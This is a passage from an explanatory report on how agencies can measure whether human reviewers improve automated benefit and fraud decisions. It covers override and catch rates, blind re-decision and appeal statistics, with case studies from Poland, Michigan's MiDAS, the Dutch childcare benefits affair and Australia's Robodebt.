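Without review, the software would make 500 wrong decisions, so the reviewers now introduce more errors than they correct. A manager who watches only the override rate would see no change.

With *o* as the override rate, the relation is

remaining error rate = *e* + *o* − 2*ed*

When *e* is 5% and *o* is 4.9%, the remaining error rate can be anything from 0.1% to 9.9%, depending on how many of the changes were right.

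A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. If it drops from 4.9% to 3.2%, the supplier may have cut the software's error rate to 2%, which would leave 2.8% of decisions wrong after review. Or the software may be no better and the reviewers may be overriding fewer of both its correct and incorrect outputs. With a catch rate of 30% and a false override rate of 1.75%, they would leave 5.2% of decisions wrong.

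The catch rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate, *o*/*e*. If reviewers change 1% of outputs and the software is wrong in 5% of cases, they catch at most a fifth of the errors.

An agency can also have a second official check whether a sample of the overrides were right. In the example, 61% of overrides were right at launch and only 20% were a year later. A random sample of 50 overrides is enough to tell these two rates apart. If *j* is the share of overrides that were right, the catch rate is *oj*/*e*, but the agency still needs a separate estimate of *e*, the software's error rate.

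### What to collect instead

No single measure is enough, because each one misses or exaggerates something.

| Measure | What it helps to estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-decision of a random sample | Share of final decisions that are wrong | Misses errors when the file itself is wrong or incomplete |
| Seeded errors | Catch rate | Too high if staff recognise the tests or real errors are harder |
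| Time per case | Files that nobody can have read | A long time proves little, since a file can stay open over lunch |
| Differences between reviewers | Who works unusually | Doesn't show who is right, and their cases may differ |
| Differences between groups of claimants | Whether review protects some people less | Small groups give unstable figures |
| Appeal results | Errors that claimants noticed and contested | Misses wrong payments and people who gave up |

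In blind re-decision, a second official decides a finished case again from the full file, without seeing the software's output or the first official's decision. The city needs to re-decide about 360 randomly chosen cases this way to measure a remaining error rate of about 4% to within two percentage points.

The second official makes mistakes too. If she errs in 8% of cases, independently of the first decision, her decision will differ from the first in about 11% of the sample, nearly three times the true error rate. A third official therefore has to settle the 40 or so disagreements. Someone should also phone the claimant in some of the sampled cases, because rereading the file won't reveal a document that never reached it.

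The city can keep seeding errors at a low rate after launch. Spread over a year and 20 reviewers, the 153 errors in the earlier sample-size example come to less than one per reviewer per month. That is enough for a usable annual figure but not to reveal a sudden decline, so the city should seed more errors after a software update or a rise in caseload.

Comparisons between reviewers are fair only if the city assigns cases at random. If each reviewer handles 500 cases and the average override rate is 4.9%, chance alone would put most reviewers between 15 and 34 overrides. A reviewer with three or sixty overrides deserves a closer look. But a normal count doesn't prove good work, because the skilled bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues overrode the algorithm about as often as the others.

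Appeals are a poor measure of the overall error rate because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose 300 of 3,000 refusals are wrong, and 20% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal but only 2% of the others do. If the tribunal decides every case correctly, it will overturn 53% of the decisions it sees, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong. If a confusing new letter then halves the number of appeals, the agency may think its decisions have improved.

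Appeal results also arrive late. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), the median time from lodgement to resolution for Australian tribunal cases in 2023–24 was 16 weeks for Services Australia, which pays benefits, and 127 weeks for the Department of Home Affairs, which handles visas. The tribunal can consider evidence that the original official never had, so an overturned decision wasn't necessarily careless. The Ombudsman recommends that senior managers see overturn, settlement and withdrawal rates every quarter. Settlements matter because an agency that settles the cases it expects to lose will have a misleadingly low overturn rate.

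Individual appeals can be more informative than appeal totals. One well-reasoned ruling that a calculation method is unlawful can cast doubt on thousands of decisions that no other measure has flagged.

### Poland's near-absent overrides

The algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers into three categories used eight items from their registration and 15 from a computer-based interview, according to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. Advisers asked questions that sounded open but had fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for instance, had 22 possible answers. The algorithm put 2% of people in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and the category determined what help they could apply for.

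Advisers changed very few of these classifications. A low override rate is harmless if the software is nearly always right, but there was good reason to doubt that here. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data about job seekers were unreliable, and that the tool's designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance instead of to the results of their analyses. If the tool misplaced even one person in ten and advisers changed one classification in a hundred, the advisers could have corrected at most a tenth of its errors.

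This was partly a failure of review, since advisers had too little time and some managers discouraged changes. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on advisers' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. More training would have addressed only some of these influences.

The rest was a failure of the tool. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues also concluded that its designers had misconceived its main variable, "employment potential". An adviser can correct a wrong date of birth, but it's much less clear how she would correct a score for a faulty concept. Blind re-decision could have exposed this problem. If two experienced advisers, working separately without the score, often put the same person in different categories, the agency has no reliable standard for judging either the tool or an override.

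According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, profiling deprived people of a right of appeal, so appeals gave no warning of problems. An agency in that position has to sample decisions itself, because it can't infer anything from claimants' silence.

### Michigan with and without investigators

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud. The computer made some fraud findings alone, and an investigator took part in others. The agency later reopened all the findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

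| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reopened | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators probably helped reduce the error rate, partly because their cases included contact with the claimant, but the two groups of cases probably also differed from the beginning. Nobody assigned the cases at random, and the table leaves out any suspicions that investigators dismissed. If both groups had started with the same share of false accusations, the investigators would have had to remove at least 86% of the false accusations to bring the share down from 85% to 44%, and few reviewers in the experiments came close to that.

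The 44% doesn't measure how much investigators overlooked, either. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases that involved staff.

| Reason for the reversal | Share | Could the investigator have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | Only by rejecting the agency's method |
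| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | Perhaps, by reaching the claimant earlier |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | No, but the agency could have reopened the case |
| There was no overpayment | 5% | Yes |
| The appeals body sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

Averaging made people appear to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed it. An investigator who followed the agency's method perfectly would have confirmed the resulting findings, and so would a colleague who decided the cases again under the same rules. Review failed most clearly in the roughly 340 cases with no overpayment, because there can be no fraud without one.

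Some sources give higher error rates for MiDAS. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) traces to a review of only some of the cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives 92%, because judges affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals. The 85% figure is a better estimate for decisions by the computer alone, because it covers all the unappealed ones. All these figures are for accusations of fraud. In most of the cases it reversed, the agency still held that people had received money they weren't entitled to, but not that they had meant to cheat.

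The 8% was a clear warning, and so was the appeals backlog, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But both came only from people who managed to appeal. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so some of them could not appeal in time.

Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but at first it reopened only the cases that the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes how it turned to the rest after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, raised concerns about them. If the agency had assumed that a case was sound because an investigator was involved, nearly 10,000 false findings would have stood.

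### A flag without a reason in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials manually reviewed the applications that a risk model had scored highest. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that they received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. Officials therefore knew that an application had been flagged as suspicious, but couldn't check the grounds for suspicion or see that nationality had contributed to the score.

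Withholding the model's reason for selecting a case can be sensible if staff also don't know whether the model selected it, as in DWP's checks of Universal Credit advances. The Dutch officials were worse off because they knew the model had selected a family but not why, so they had grounds to distrust the family and no way to check whether those grounds were sound.

An agency can use copies of closed files to measure how a high-risk flag affects reviewers. It gives the same files to two groups of officials and tells only one group that the model flagged them as high-risk. If that group finds many more irregularities, the flag is influencing the reviewers as well as selecting the cases.

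Better review would not have prevented all the harm, because an official who knew exactly why the model had flagged a family could still have sent that family a ruinous bill. For years the tax authority reclaimed a family's entire childcare benefit over small mistakes, such as not paying part of the family's own contribution. The highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until 2019.

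### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Before Robodebt, Australia's welfare department compared the income people reported with tax records and found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the riskiest. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 interventions, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Glenn (2017). The department made this possible partly by no longer asking employers for wage records. Claimants had to find the evidence themselves, and if they didn't, the software spread their income evenly over the period of employment.

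Suppose a woman earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. If the tax record shows the job lasting the whole year, the software assigns 500 dollars to every fortnight, and she appears to have hidden 6,500 dollars of income. To disprove this, she needs payslips that may be six years old, although the tax office requires people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years.

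When staff used better evidence to reassess the debts of six of the people whose complaints Glenn described, the total fell from about 20,600 dollars to about 1,700. People who complain to an ombudsman are hardly typical, so these cases don't give an error rate for the scheme. But all six debts fell by more than three-quarters, which should have prompted the department to check a random sample.

Glenn suggested testing "a sizeable sample" that included people who had never replied. He also found that the department had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low, yet he was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information it had. In about 20% of cases, people explained the discrepancy and owed nothing. Glenn objected to calling this an error rate, which is fair because those people had received only a question. But the figure leaves out people who never answered and whose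 debts were therefore calculated from averaged income.

Complaints weren't a reliable guide either. The department reported receiving fewer than one complaint for every 100 letters it sent, but it didn't record every request for help or reassessment as a complaint.

The royal commission that investigated Robodebt found that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). According to Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission's key message was that there should have been a human in the loop.

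A human in the loop would have helped many individuals but would not have made the scheme lawful. In the year before the online system, staff had applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) declared debt decisions invalid if they relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. A caseworker could have prevented an invalid debt by asking the employer for the person's real wages, but not by checking the arithmetic and signing the notice.

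The clearest warning came from the tribunal, where Terry Carney, a member, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was an unlawful basis for debts. He ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* notes that decisions at this level aren't public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling. The royal commission found that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions and passing on what they learned.

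The scheme continued until November 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved 475 million dollars in compensation, puts the unlawful debts at 1.763 billion dollars or more, against about 433,000 people. It also records that the government had received legal advice against averaging, so the problem went beyond warnings not reaching the people who could act on them.

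### Rules for changing the arrangement

An agency should decide before launch which results will make it change the system, and name the person who has to act on them. Once it has counted the savings in its budget, it will tend to treat bad results as a reason for more study rather than a reason to change the system.

**Repairing review or lowering the level of automation.** If reviewers spoil more decisions than they correct, the agency doesn't always have to go back to manual work. In the example at the start of this section, 7.9% of decisions end up wrong, compared with an assumed 8% when officials decide alone. Having a second official check the 490 overrides would cost less than returning to manual work. If she judged 90% of them correctly, the error rate would fall to about 4.5%, which is also lower than that of the software alone.

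It makes sense to lower the automation level when officials do better without a particular output. If seeded tests show that reviewers rarely notice what a summary leaves out, while colleagues who read the file find it, the city should replace the summary with highlights in the original documents, even if its other tools work well.

**An agency should suspend a step when the same fault may be harming many people and reviewers can't reliably see it.** It shouldn't wait for a precise error rate. It should first stop refusals, penalties and debt notices, and continue payments where it can, because switching everything off could leave eligible people without money. It should do the same after a ruling that the method is unlawful. The agency can appeal to a higher court, but it should stop using the method against people in the meantime.

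**The agency should reopen every past decision that the fault could have changed**, including those an official signed and those nobody appealed. If it doesn't know how far the problem extends, it can start with a random sample. At 20 minutes a case, finding one wrong decision takes about 45 minutes when 44% are wrong, as in Michigan's cases with staff involvement, but more than 33 hours when 1% are. When errors are that rare, the agency should narrow the search, for example to claims where the register entry was more than two months old.

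Claimants shouldn't have to apply for this. The agency should pause debt collection while it checks, and use its own powers to get records from employers. If it can't find evidence to support an old debt, it should cancel the debt.

**The city should reduce review when measurements show that it no longer helps.** In the earlier example, the system erred in only 2% of cases, and review raised the share of wrong decisions to almost 3%. With results like that, the city could stop reviewing straightforward grants, provided the law allows it and the safeguards for automated decisions are in place. It should examine wrong refusals separately and check that the result holds for each main group of claimants. If officials re-decide 300 randomly chosen grants and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

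The city should make this change for one type of case at a time and keep re-deciding a random sample of cases. Once nobody reviews the grants, there will be no overrides that could signal that an update has made the software worse, and few people will appeal a decision that wrongly gave them money.
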